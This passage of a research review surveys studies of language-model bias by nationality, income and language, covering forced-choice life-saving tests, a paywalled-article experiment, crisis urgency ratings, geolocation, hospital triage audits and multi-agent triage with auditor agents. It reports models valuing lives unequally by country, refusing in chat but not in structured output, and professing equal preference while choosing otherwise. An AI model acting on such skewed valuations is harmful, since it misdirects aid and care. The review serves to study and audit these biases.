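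Models targeted Israelis least, followed by Nigerians, Indians and Mexicans. They targeted Russians most, then Australians and the French. GPT-4o also favoured Nigerians and Indians, but the rest of the ranking fits income poorly. Models targeted Koreans and Japanese less than Egyptians, and Indonesians and Turks more than Germans. Americans were the 12th least targeted of the 20 nationalities, so models don't generally value American lives as little as GPT-4o did. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did target Americans slightly more often than Chinese people, while Grok targeted Chinese people most.

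The amount of news coverage doesn't explain the order either, since Israel and Russia both get a great deal of it but are at opposite ends. White Circle suggests that training against antisemitism protects Jewish people, and that the tone of Western reporting may explain the results for France and Russia. It presents these as guesses and says it found correlations, not causes.

White Circle's main finding is that every model showed statistically significant bias, but with this many runs, even a trivial bias can be significant. In a test with 50,000 runs, a selection rate of 25.5% would differ significantly from the 25% expected by chance. Stronger evidence is that some models picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time while describing the choice as random.

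Business software often requires a model to reply in a fixed data structure instead of ordinary sentences. In that format, most models refused far less often and their answers were more skewed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 78% of the rescue scenarios when it could write freely and none in the fixed format. However, rescue refusals rose for Gemini Flash, Mistral Large and Kimi K2.5. When a model refuses most cases, the ones it answers are probably an unusual selection, so part of the apparent increase in skew may come from adding the cases it refused when writing freely.

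This is probably KillBench's most useful result for anyone building an automated system, and it is relevant to the triage simulator that other researchers have since built on the benchmark. If a model refuses to rank people by nationality in a chat window, a developer can't assume that it will also refuse inside the finished product.

### A professor with one article to share

The best evidence on why models favour some countries comes from an experiment about sharing scientific articles, which matters less than saving lives. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives emailed requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV.

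In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved every one, whatever country it came from. These results couldn't show a preference, so the researchers changed the design. The professor now had two requesters of the same academic rank, one from the Global North and one from the Global South, and could say yes to only one.

They paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern ones, for 2,560 pairs. With four academic ranks, three kinds of request and both orders, the full design had 307,200 prompts. The results below are averages over both orders.

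| Model | Chose the southern requester | Estimate if both countries had equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

Income explains most of the three large models' choices. The study's list of southern countries includes rich ones such as Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so AlDahoul and colleagues could separate the effect of income from that of being in the Global South. The odds that a model chose the southern requester fell by a factor of nine or ten for each tenfold increase in that country's income per head. If a model chose the southern requester 90% of the time when income per head was $1,000, it would do so only about half the time at $10,000.

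All three large models almost always chose requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda. When the southern country was the richer of the two, as with Qatar and Greece, they chose its requester only 38 to 44% of the time.

At equal income, Claude had no clear preference, Gemini leaned slightly towards the South and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. These estimates come from a fitted curve and are fairly uncertain. GPT-4o's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 49%.

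The large models favoured the South most strongly when the request was for a paywalled article and least when it was for a CV. When two tenured professors asked for a CV, GPT-4o and Claude split their choices about evenly. This would make sense if the models were responding to need, because a researcher whose university can't afford journal subscriptions needs the article more than a colleague at a rich university does, but doesn't have a greater need for a CV. However, the CV prompt was also the only one to state why the person wanted the document, which may explain some of the difference.

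The two small models, which can run on a laptop or phone, preferred the North at any income. They often cited the North's strong academic tradition, while the large models cited limited resources and barriers to access. All the models gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons may not have driven the choice. The order of the requesters also affected the small models' choices. Llama typically chose the southern requester 4.6% of the time when the northern one came first and 51.9% of the time when the southern one did.

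AlDahoul and colleagues consider it possible that small models with less post-training inherit their judgments more directly from their training text. But the small and large models they studied differ in size, reasoning ability and training data as well as post-training. They recommend comparing one model before and after post-training.

The study was inspired by an audit in which Ibrahim and colleagues emailed academics to request an article. Requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive it than those with German names. The small models' choices lean the same way as the academics', and the large models' choices lean the other way. The comparison is loose because the academics could have said yes to everyone, while the models had to choose.

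Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its responses, usually objecting that picking someone by nationality would be discrimination. Even its refusals depended on the order of the requesters, which was irrelevant to the choice. It refused almost six times as often when the northern requester came first as when the southern one did.

### Why ChatGPT also ranks rich countries first

The audit by Kerche and colleagues seems to contradict all this, because GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the Global North across the audit's 20.3 million comparisons of places.

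Kerche and colleagues asked about each pair of places twice, in both orders. A place gained a point if the model picked it both times and lost a point if the model picked the other place both times. Otherwise its score didn't change. With 197 countries, scores could run from −196 to 196. France came first for bread and for artistic people, while small countries such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands came at the bottom. They attribute these low rankings partly to how little English text describes such places. The format makes a model choose even when it has little basis for an answer, as when its training text contained almost nothing about Marshallese baking.

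The difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the contradiction. The researchers compared the two models on just one question, which country is more LGBTQ-friendly, and the models' choices differed by only 3%.

A better explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Kerche and colleagues asked which place is better, while Mazeika and colleagues asked whom to help, as did AlDahoul and colleagues. A model can rate Chad as less safe and less stable than Switzerland and therefore decide that a person in Chad needs help more. The large models in the professor experiment could only have favoured low-income countries by recognizing them as poor.

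The effect of a low ranking therefore depends on what someone uses it for. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) warns that AI's answers reflect biases in its data and don't represent the world evenly. A ranking that puts Chad last could amplify inequality if investors or tourists followed it, but it might send more money to Chad if an aid agency used it to find places in trouble.

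The two studies also differ on whether choices are transitive, meaning that a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Kerche and colleagues found that this didn't hold for GPT-4o or any other model they tested. Mazeika and colleagues found violations in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The findings may both be right. Kerche and colleagues give no rate, so even rare violations could have led to their conclusion. Asking which country has better vibes also produces more near-ties than asking a model to choose between outcomes such as nuclear war and a free kayak.

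### The same questions in a news article or a vlog

The experiments so far mostly asked models bare questions. In practice, models usually choose between countries as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether this matters by repeating smaller versions of the Kerche and Mazeika experiments in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models.

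The country comparisons covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. Comparing each model's choices in every pair of settings showed a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question produced a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5%, about what chance alone would give. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found under typing errors and new labels therefore doesn't guarantee stability across tasks.

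The setting barely changed the average gap between North and South on factual traits, but on matters of taste it moved the gap by about 1.9 places in a ranking of 15. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further north on the bare question and further south in the video script. This suggests that Kerche and colleagues, who also used bare questions, measured the bias near the northern end of its range. The northern lean in their audit may be real, but a user who asks ChatGPT for a video script could see a weaker one, or even a southern lean.

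Trhlik and colleagues then repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt, whatever they were writing. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, and outcomes about human lives in different regions were among the least stable.

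They calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each setting, then compared the largest rate with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. Claude's rates varied most, at 3.68-fold, and the smallest Llama's varied least, at 1.69-fold. The rate between money and a human life varied 1.89-fold, so a model that treated a life as equal to $1 million in one setting might treat it as equal to nearly $2 million in another.

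Trhlik and colleagues take the ratio of two utilities, counting "no change" as zero. Mazeika and colleagues instead calculate their exchange rate from logarithmic curves over many quantities, so the two measures can differ. In the invented example, the utilities of one life in Country B and one in Country A have a ratio of 2.5, but the curves give an exchange rate of 3.3.

Curve-based rates may well be less stable. Suppose a new setting raises the utility of lives in Country B by 0.5 and leaves the slope unchanged. The ratio rises 1.5-fold, from 2.5 to 3.75, but the curve-based rate rises 2.7-fold, from 3.3 to 9, because the utility gap is in an exponent, as it was in the estimates of how many deaths a disaster needs to make the news. But some of the largest shifts that Trhlik and colleagues report may be artifacts of division, because a ratio changes sharply when the utility in the denominator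 is close to zero.

GPT-4o's ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life therefore comes from one model answering one kind of bare question. Trhlik and colleagues tested five other models, so their figures can't show how much GPT-4o's ratio might vary. They also didn't repeat KillBench or the professor experiment. KillBench used 20 scenarios, which makes its results less likely to depend on a single setting. The professor experiment used one prompt for each kind of request and told models to analyse both people before choosing, which may have encouraged them to think about need.

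There is better evidence that large models tend to help people from low-income countries than there is for any exchange rate. GPT-4o showed this tendency in two quite different experiments, and Gemini and Claude showed it in one that covered 2,560 country pairs. KillBench supports it only in part, through its results for Nigerians and Indians.

### Does the forced choice create the preference?

As in AlDahoul and colleagues' work, the models in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, declined to take sides until they had to. The researchers first offered them a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one, but removed the balanced option because all the models chose it every time.

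In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country experiment with an added option for indifference, and GPT-4o then valued lives equally regardless of nationality. They argue that narrow experiments can give a misleading picture of a model's values. They also found that reversing the order of the answer scale in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

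Mazeika and colleagues can partly answer this objection because their method can register indifference. A model with no preference often answers "A" every time, whichever outcome "A" stands for. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into an even split, which also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. The gap between Nigerian and American lives remained after this correction.

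A tie-breaking habit would also remain after the correction. A model that rates two lives equally but breaks every tie in favour of the poorer country would choose the Nigerian in both orders, and would choose "equal" if that option were offered. Both results would be correct. Tie-breaking alone can't explain why a model would choose one life over nine, because those options aren't tied. It could explain that choice if the model also gave little weight to the numbers, which is what a shallow slope would mean.

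An answer of "equal" isn't conclusive either, because post-training may have trained a model to answer that all lives count equally without making it act that way. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked about their stated preferences, the models gave one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Equal preference" means that neither option is preferred, while "depends" means that the choice requires more information. For example, if the question is about a professor with two identical requests, "it depends who already has access to the journal" would be an excellent reply.

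In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything else the models do. They first repeated the utility method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models again ranked lives by nationality coherently, and the fitted utilities predicted 93% of new choices correctly. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

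The prize made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. A panel of other models, which wasn't told which prize was at stake, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the panel could detect the improvement. Models that rank Nigerian lives first therefore don't appear to write better essays when those lives are the prize.

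Essay quality is a strange test of whether a model would misdirect aid, however. Zhou and Ackerman cite a closer test by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match their advice on donations and what they refused to do. It makes sense that a preference would affect how a model chooses between beneficiaries but not how it translates a paragraph.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their behaviour in strategic games that involved bargaining. The models seemed more concerned about the other player's payoff in their answers than in the games. A model that is generous in a one-off choice between strangers may be less generous when it has its own goals to pursue.

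### Favouring the poor: a bias or a sensible inference?

When two requests are identical apart from the country, the country is the only information the model has about need. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of researchers in a rich country can already read a given journal, but only 30% in a poor one can. Only 10% of requesters from the rich country would need the professor's copy of the article, compared with 70% from the poor one, so sending it to the poor country would be seven times as likely to help. A thoughtful human professor might also choose the poorer country, and AlDahoul and colleagues accept that the large models' rule is a defensible way to break a tie. They call it a bias only in the sense of a systematic preference.

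The inference is much weaker when lives are at stake. If two people will die without treatment, being Nigerian doesn't make one of them need it more. If equal harms count equally, a model should have no preference between them. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could favour the Nigerian on the grounds that this person has probably had a harder life, but they would need a further argument to justify any particular ratio, especially one as high as 20 to one. KillBench's results are harder still to defend as judgments about need, because no view about poverty would justify protecting Japanese people more than Egyptians.

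Whether equal treatment is the right baseline also depends on who is being compared. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues studied how models treat the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They argue that equal treatment isn't a natural baseline for countries, because countries behave differently, and they prefer to compare models' portrayals with the voting record. That is reasonable for judging governments, but it doesn't support ranking a French patient below a Mexican one, because the voting record is evidence about governments, not individual patients.

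In the same study, the direction of bias changed with the task. Most of the four models tested were harsh on the United States when asked which council member was more irresponsible. But when they played the American representative, they voted for resolutions more often than the United States had, which the researchers count as a positive bias.

As with ratings of a crisis, a tester can separate inference from bias by stating the facts. If a model still favoured the poorer country after reading that both universities subscribe to the journal, it would be responding to the country itself. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest testing whether nationality still affects the model's choice when the request includes such details. Their equal-income estimate only partly separates inference from bias, because it equalizes the average incomes of two countries, while a professor in Addis Ababa may have better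 library access than one at a small college in Portugal.

### From two strangers to a real disaster

If GPT-4o's rate of 20 to one applied to disasters, it would judge a flood that killed five Nigerians to be about as bad as one that killed 100 Americans. None of these experiments tested that, because they asked models to choose between lives or requests, not to rate the severity of a reported flood.

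Two real disasters almost never have the same death toll, number of people displaced and damage to hospitals, and a preference that decides between identical requests may have no influence when one flood is ten times worse than another. Reports also don't compete when a model rates them one at a time. The professor pilot worked this way, and every requester got a yes. An agency could therefore see no tilt when it asks a model to score each report separately, but a strong one when it asks the same model which of two reports to handle first.

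Nationality also differs from location. KillBench varies the nationality of individuals, but a report of an earthquake names a place, and the victims may include migrant workers and tourists. The model associates the place name with what it has learned about that country's wars, building standards and government. Those associations could easily affect a severity rating more than any preference between nationalities, and they could shift it in the opposite direction.

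The experiments also present both options to the model. Outside the experiments, a preference for helping Chadians can't affect how a model responds to a flood in Chad if the model has no information about the flood.

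## Triage simulations and urgency ratings

In a triage simulation, a model rates the urgency of one case at a time, and the ratings determine who gets help. Unlike a forced choice, this allows ties. But a model could rate every report from one country a level too low without ever comparing two countries, and no single rating would look odd.

The harm from a wrong urgency rating depends on where help runs out. Suppose a relief team can answer 40 calls a day, and a model rates 30 calls critical, 50 high and 100 medium. The team answers all the critical calls and 10 of the high ones. If the model wrongly lowers a call from critical to high, the caller's chance of getting help drops from 100% to about 20%. If it wrongly lowers a call from medium to low, the caller loses nothing, because the team wouldn't have reached the medium calls anyway. Most audits report how often ratings change, which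 doesn't measure how often callers lose help.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The direction of a model's bias can depend on whether it rates appeals one at a time or ranks them together. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals were written in the style of American crowdfunding pages, with names suggesting that the claimants were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave the three minority groups slightly higher priority than white claimants, by 0.05 to 0.09 points. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants slightly below white ones, and probably Hispanic claimants too, though the effects in both formats were tiny.

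Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical apart from the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each claimant had a different story, equal splits almost disappeared, which is reasonable because some stories describe greater need. Lukk rotated the names across the stories, so the names should have made no difference on average, but the average gap between white and other claimants was $121, compared with $36 when the appeals were identical.

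One explanation is that models recognize an obvious matched pair as a test of bias, or have trained on similar pairs. If so, a test that changes only "Ukraine" to "Ethiopia" in a report may understate how differently a model treats real reports from the two countries.

The cause of the hardship mattered much more than the name. Models gave people who had lost their income through layoffs or other outside causes $469 more than people whose own choices had caused the problem. People whose choices were to blame got $691 more than those with a stigmatized cause such as heavy drinking. A model might similarly give more weight to a famine that follows a drought than to one that follows a civil war, though Lukk didn't test crises.

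### One gas leak in six languages

People caught in a disaster usually report it in their own language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested whether a report's language affects the urgency rating a model gives it. They had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios at six levels of urgency, selected 100, and translated these into 29 other languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. (The February preprint gives the count as "over 32 languages", which the June conference version corrects.) Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi labelled the urgency of half the scenarios in English and half in their own language. Llama 3.2, a family of small open models from Meta, labelled the scenarios in every language.

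The human readers largely agreed on urgency across languages, but Llama's labels for the same scenario ranged from not urgent to critical. The table shows its labels for a report that a major gas leak in a residential area required immediate evacuation and repair teams. The last column gives scores from a separate test of how well the smallest Llama 3.2 model translates each language into English. A score below 20 out of 100 means that much of the information is lost.

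| Language of the report | Llama's label | Llama's score for translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| English | Critical | – |
| Indonesian | Critical | 34.9 |
| Latin American Spanish | High | 42.0 |
| Chinese | Medium | 13.1 |
| Marathi | Low | 12.8 |
| Amharic | Not urgent | 1.4 |

NLLB may have weakened the warning in translation, or Llama may have processed Amharic too poorly to detect it. The most worrying possibility is that Llama interpreted the report correctly and still rated it less urgent in Amharic.

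Human readers rated the same machine translations as Llama did, which helps to separate translation errors from the model's own judgments. They rated the urgency of an order to evacuate a flood zone as high in Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, so the translations had kept the urgency. Llama labelled the order critical in Spanish, medium in Bengali, very low in Greek and not urgent in Hindi, and bad translation can't explain those differences.

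Poor comprehension is the most likely cause of most of these differences between languages. For the gas leak, Llama's labels roughly follow how well it reads each language, and its Amharic score of 1.4 is close to guessing. But Llama gave the flood a lower label in Hindi than in Bengali, even though it reads Hindi better. No human reader checked the Amharic text, so a poor translation could still be responsible there. Translation also occasionally misled people, who rated some scenarios critical in English but "not urgent" in another language.

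Ticona and Anastasopoulos chose their flood examples from the cases where Llama and the human readers differed most clearly, so the examples aren't typical. In 16 of the 30 languages, Llama failed to give a usable label for at least 80% of the scenarios. In the other 14, its errors usually overstated the urgency. Of the scenarios it called medium in English, 51.5% became high after translation and the rest stayed medium. Overstating urgency is safer for the individual caller, but when most calls are rated near the top, the ratings don't help a team choose between them.

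The experiment used one small model and invented scenarios. Each language had two readers, but each scenario got only one human label per language, so the experiment could not measure how much Hindi speakers, for example, disagree among themselves. All the readers were graduate students working in the United States, not emergency staff. Larger models read these languages much better, but Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite work by Khullar and colleagues in which models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 did worse on health messages in South Asian languages when people typed them in Latin letters.

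These results concern the language in which a crisis is described, not the country where it happens. A United Nations report in English about an Ethiopian town would avoid the problem entirely, while a text message in Amharic from that town might not. ChatGPT's death-toll estimates for airstrikes also varied with the language of the question, but there the model was relying on what it had learned in training, while here the prompt contained every fact.

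### Putting a report on the map

A correct urgency label is of little use if the system puts the emergency in the wrong place. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2025) tested both finding place names and linking them to coordinates, using 467 English-language documents about humanitarian operations.

At the first step, language models nearly eliminated the gap between regions. SpaCy's medium-sized model, an older standard program, missed 28% of place names in Asia and 25% in Africa, but only 6% in Europe. GPT-5 missed 1 to 2% on every continent. The comparison may slightly favour language models, because the annotators partly used GPT-4o's output to correct their answer key.

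For the second step, the researchers used 969 place names from 47 of the documents to compare an older rule-based system with a language model that could search GeoNames, a public database of places, and use the surrounding text to choose between candidates. The older system put "central Mediterranean" in the Philippine city of Davao, which has "central" among its alternative names in the database, and "Dar-fur" in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. The language model got the Mediterranean right and narrowed Darfur to North Darfur, which was still wrong but much closer.

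The table gives the share of places that each system failed to put within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the correct location.

| Income level of the country | Rule-based system | Language model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 25% |
| Lower-middle | 44% | 21% |
| Upper-middle | 42% | 23% |
| High | 65% | 7% |

Cafferata and colleagues point out that the gap between the best and worst income groups fell by about half, from 35 percentage points to 18. However, the gap also changed direction. The older system did worst in rich countries, and the language model does worst in the poorest ones. Switching to the language model cut errors by 58 points in high-income countries and by only 5 in low-income countries. By continent, it failed on 25% of African places and 24% of Asian ones, compared with 6% in the Americas and none in Europe. (Europe supplied fewer than 2% of the place names in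 the full set of documents, so the zero probably rests on about 20 names or fewer.)

An aid agency should still prefer the language model, because it was more accurate in every group. But a skew against poorer places remains. The model may be one source of it, but GeoNames may also be, since it has its own geographic biases and a model that searches it will inherit them.

### Do ratings rise with the number of deaths?

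An urgency rating on a five-point scale can't rise in proportion to deaths. If 10 deaths were rated 1, 100 deaths would have to be rated 10. A more sensible scale might go up one level for every tenfold increase in deaths. A rating that ignored the death toll would be a problem, as would one that rose faster with deaths in Italy than with deaths in Bangladesh.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested how 16 models respond to the number of victims. Acting as an evaluator for a charity, each model decided how much of $5 to give to a humanitarian cause. The number of victims ranged from 1 to 3,000,000. Raiyan reports "perfect quantity neglect", meaning the number made no difference to the donation.

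The test is a poor measure of whether a model recognizes severity. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether 1,000 people are hungry or 3,000,000, so there is no obvious reason to give more in the larger famine. The $5 cap also leaves little room for donations to vary, and some models gave the full amount almost every time. *does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*, an early forum test of GPT-3.5, found that the spending the model suggested didn't rise in proportion to the size of a company's problem. That test is less flawed because a bigger problem can justify a bigger budget.

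Models do respond to numbers when they compare outcomes directly. In the nationality rankings that Zhou and Ackerman collected, Qwen3.5 9B's three highest-ranked outcomes were saving 60 people in Bangladesh, in Yemen and in Sudan. Its three lowest were saving one person in Saudi Arabia, in Russia and in the Maldives. Both the number and the country seem to have mattered, though six outcomes aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

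The response may also depend on whether the case arrives as text or as a picture. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini favoured saving more lives when given a dilemma as text, but that this tendency almost vanished when the dilemma was an image. Gemini largely did not show this drop. An agency that receives photographs from the field would need to test models on both text and images.

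None of these experiments had models rate real or realistic disasters while varying both the death toll and the country. They therefore wouldn't have detected a model that weighs deaths well in general but gives them less weight in some countries.

### A named child or a famine of millions

Raiyan's main experiment compared a named victim with a statistical description of people in the same situation. Psychologists have long reported that people give more to a named child than to a large group, although a recent large replication found no such effect for hypothetical donations. On average across the 16 models, the named victim got $4.06 and the statistical group got $3.79. The effect was about twice as large as the average in human studies.

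Individual models differed widely from the average. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the named victim and $3.18 to the group, while GPT-5.2 gave more to the group ($3.95) than to the named victim ($3.27). Claude Opus 4.6 gave about $3 to both. Post-training seems to strengthen the effect in some models. In Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.47 standard deviations before instruction training to 1.38 after. Telling models to think step by step about the situation also increased the effect, but telling them to work out how many lives each dollar would save removed it.

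A model that gives more weight to named people could carry the skew in news coverage into a triage system, even if it has no bias for or against any country. Heavily reported wars produce many stories about named people, while a neglected emergency may appear mainly as figures in an agency's report. The model would then rate the heavily reported war as more urgent because of how people had written about it.

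Raiyan varied the victim's location between places such as the United States, Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa while matching severity, age and detail, and found only a marginal bias between culturally near and distant victims. Of these tests, this comes closest to a matched comparison between countries, and it gives little support to the idea that models give much less weight to distant victims when the stories are otherwise the same.

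### Hospital triage audits

Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly on hospital triage than on disaster triage, because hospitals keep detailed records and use a common scale. That scale, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who can wait.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built cases from the records of a Boston emergency department and swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 of them. Across five models, the swap changed the urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. These rates alone show little about which gender is disadvantaged. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its errors were almost evenly balanced between women and men, while DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated women about twice as often as men. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 11.7% to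 0.5%, about the same as when the researchers ran the same case twice.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time to children's cases, mentioning a detail such as the family's insurance status or need for an interpreter. Although the prompt told the models to ignore such details, the phrases changed 5% of urgency ratings for the most stable model and 41% for the least stable.

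They also found that adding that a family needed an interpreter changed 26% of the ratings from Qwen2.5-7B, while adding that the family spoke English changed 19%. Much of the effect therefore came from adding any phrase at all, although the interpreter note mostly made ratings more urgent and the English note mostly made them less urgent. For the same reason, a test of countries should compare reports that name two different countries, not a report that names one with a report that names none.

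Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the models' ratings still responded to real danger. When they added that the child was having a seizure, their most stable model raised the urgency every time. Without such a check, a model that rated every patient a 3 would appear perfectly fair.

These audits show that irrelevant details can change a triage rating, but they don't show whether models treat countries unequally, because neither audit varied nationality or the place where an emergency happened. Hospital cases also include a pulse, a temperature and a list of symptoms. A two-line report of a flood has far less detail, so the model's associations with the place can affect the rating much more.

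### Nine agents and a busy reviewer

Companies often divide a decision between several copies of a model and have one copy check another's work. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether this makes triage fairer. In a simulated disaster, patients arrived over time and competed for five or eight hospital beds. The patients came in matched pairs, modelled on KillBench, who had the same medical condition but differed in nationality, religion, body type or a detail such as phone brand. GPT-4o-mini ran the triage, either as a single agent that assessed, allocated and checked each case or as nine agents with separate roles.

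Across 2,304 pairs, the two patients got different outcomes 6.9% of the time with one agent and 6.1% with nine. The gap between these rates is small enough to be chance, so dividing the work didn't measurably make the outcomes fairer.

Arslan treats every unequal outcome as bias because the two patients differed in only one attribute. Some unequal outcomes could instead come from randomness in the model's answers, or from a bed running out between one patient and the other. Pairs of identical patients would have shown how often that happens. Arslan also pools nationality with the other attributes and doesn't report which nationalities got the worse outcomes, so the 6 to 7% can't be read as a rate of bias against poorer countries.

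The single agent almost never objected to its own decisions. With nine agents, 21 of the 70 unequal outcomes (30%) still went unnoticed. When the auditors could review every case, they missed 18.4%. When they could review only one case per time step, 14 of 32 (43.8%) went unnoticed, of which 11 never reached an auditor and 3 got past one. These auditors judged the cases they saw about as well as before, but they saw only two-thirds of the unequal outcomes.

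Arslan then changed the order of the review queue without adding any reviews. Auditors first checked decisions that denied a patient a bed or whose explanation mentioned a protected attribute such as nationality. The share of unequal outcomes that reached an auditor rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share that auditors caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though this second increase could be due to chance because there were so few cases.

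Only part of this rule would work for crisis reports. Nearly all of them name a country, so selecting explanations that mention one would send almost everything to the reviewer. Checking denials first, which here means reports the model marked low, should work better. Staff will read the reports marked critical anyway, so an agency with time to check 50 of 1,000 labels a day would probably find more of the serious mistakes by checking those marked low.

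## Observation of real use: aid agencies, newsrooms and chatbot answers

News coverage influenced emergency aid long before aid agencies had language models. A skewed model could therefore add to the existing skew or work against it.

### How headlines reach aid budgets

Scott and colleagues interviewed their 30 officials in 2019 and 2020. The officials worked for 15 countries and the European Commission, which together supplied over 90% of the money for UN appeals in 2020. More than half said intense news coverage had led their department to give a crisis more emergency aid. Four others thought this could happen, and three ruled it out. One official described having to announce money within 24 or 48 hours for an emergency that affected fairly few people and hardly needed foreign help.

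The officials said news coverage puts pressure on them mostly through other people. When a disaster leads the evening news, voters write letters, members of parliament ask questions and the minister wants something to announce. One minister promised money within a couple of hours of an earthquake, before it was clear where the money would go. They said national television, newspapers and radio mattered most, while foreign outlets mattered only when national ones picked up their stories, and social media hardly mattered at all.

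News coverage has to be sudden to influence aid, but it can be about a crisis that developed slowly. In 2017 a UN campaign publicized "four famines", although only one region of one country was in famine at the time and none of the four crises had begun suddenly. Several officials said the publicity helped raise money, and some had to find funds for countries outside their priorities.

Officials said that news hardly affected their annual allocations. These budgets get little attention from the press and public, and staff have months to collect figures on need and defend them to the minister. Low coverage can even help a crisis get funding at this stage. The European Commission's aid department reserves 15% of its funding for "forgotten" crises, and media coverage is one of four equally weighted criteria in the index it uses to identify them. Almost all the donors use that index.

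The officials can't all be right about annual budgets. Many believed that other governments' allocations followed news coverage but denied that their own did, and the interviews covered nearly all the large democratic donors. Either some officials understated the influence of the news on their own budgets, or they are compensating for a bias that is smaller than they think. Understatement is quite possible, since one official said that admitting to media influence on the record would be "career limiting". That risk also makes their admissions about emergency aid fairly credible, and those admissions fit Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that American relief fell when other stories pushed disasters off television.

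Because coverage affects the two budgets in opposite ways, the same model error can help or hurt a country. Suppose an agency has a language model count the articles about each crisis, and the model misses many about Chad. Chad would look more neglected in an index of forgotten crises and might get extra money, but it would drop in a ranking of crises by number of reports.

### What aid agencies use AI for

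*Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by Geo News, describes AI projects that aid agencies showed at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, ranging from trucks to legal research. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid charity, lists nearly a dozen of its own projects in a statement (2026). The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses AI to search its records for people who have registered twice. The table sorts the main uses by how close they come to deciding whose needs come first.

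| Project | What the AI does | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| HungerMap Live (WFP) | Analyses food data to show where hunger may get worse | Ranks needs |
| Follow the Forecasts (IRC) | Combines climate forecasts with data on vulnerability to anticipate crises | Ranks needs |
| Disha (UN) | Tracks where people flee from phone data, and maps damaged buildings from satellite images | Measures needs |
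| Signpost assistant (IRC) | Drafts answers to displaced people's questions | Handles text |
| Legal assistant (UN refugee agency) | Helps lawyers find the rights refugees have in a given country | Handles text |
| Duplicate search (WFP) | Finds repeated records of the same person | Handles records |
| Sherp trucks (WFP) | Helps a remote driver steer through dangerous terrain | Logistics |

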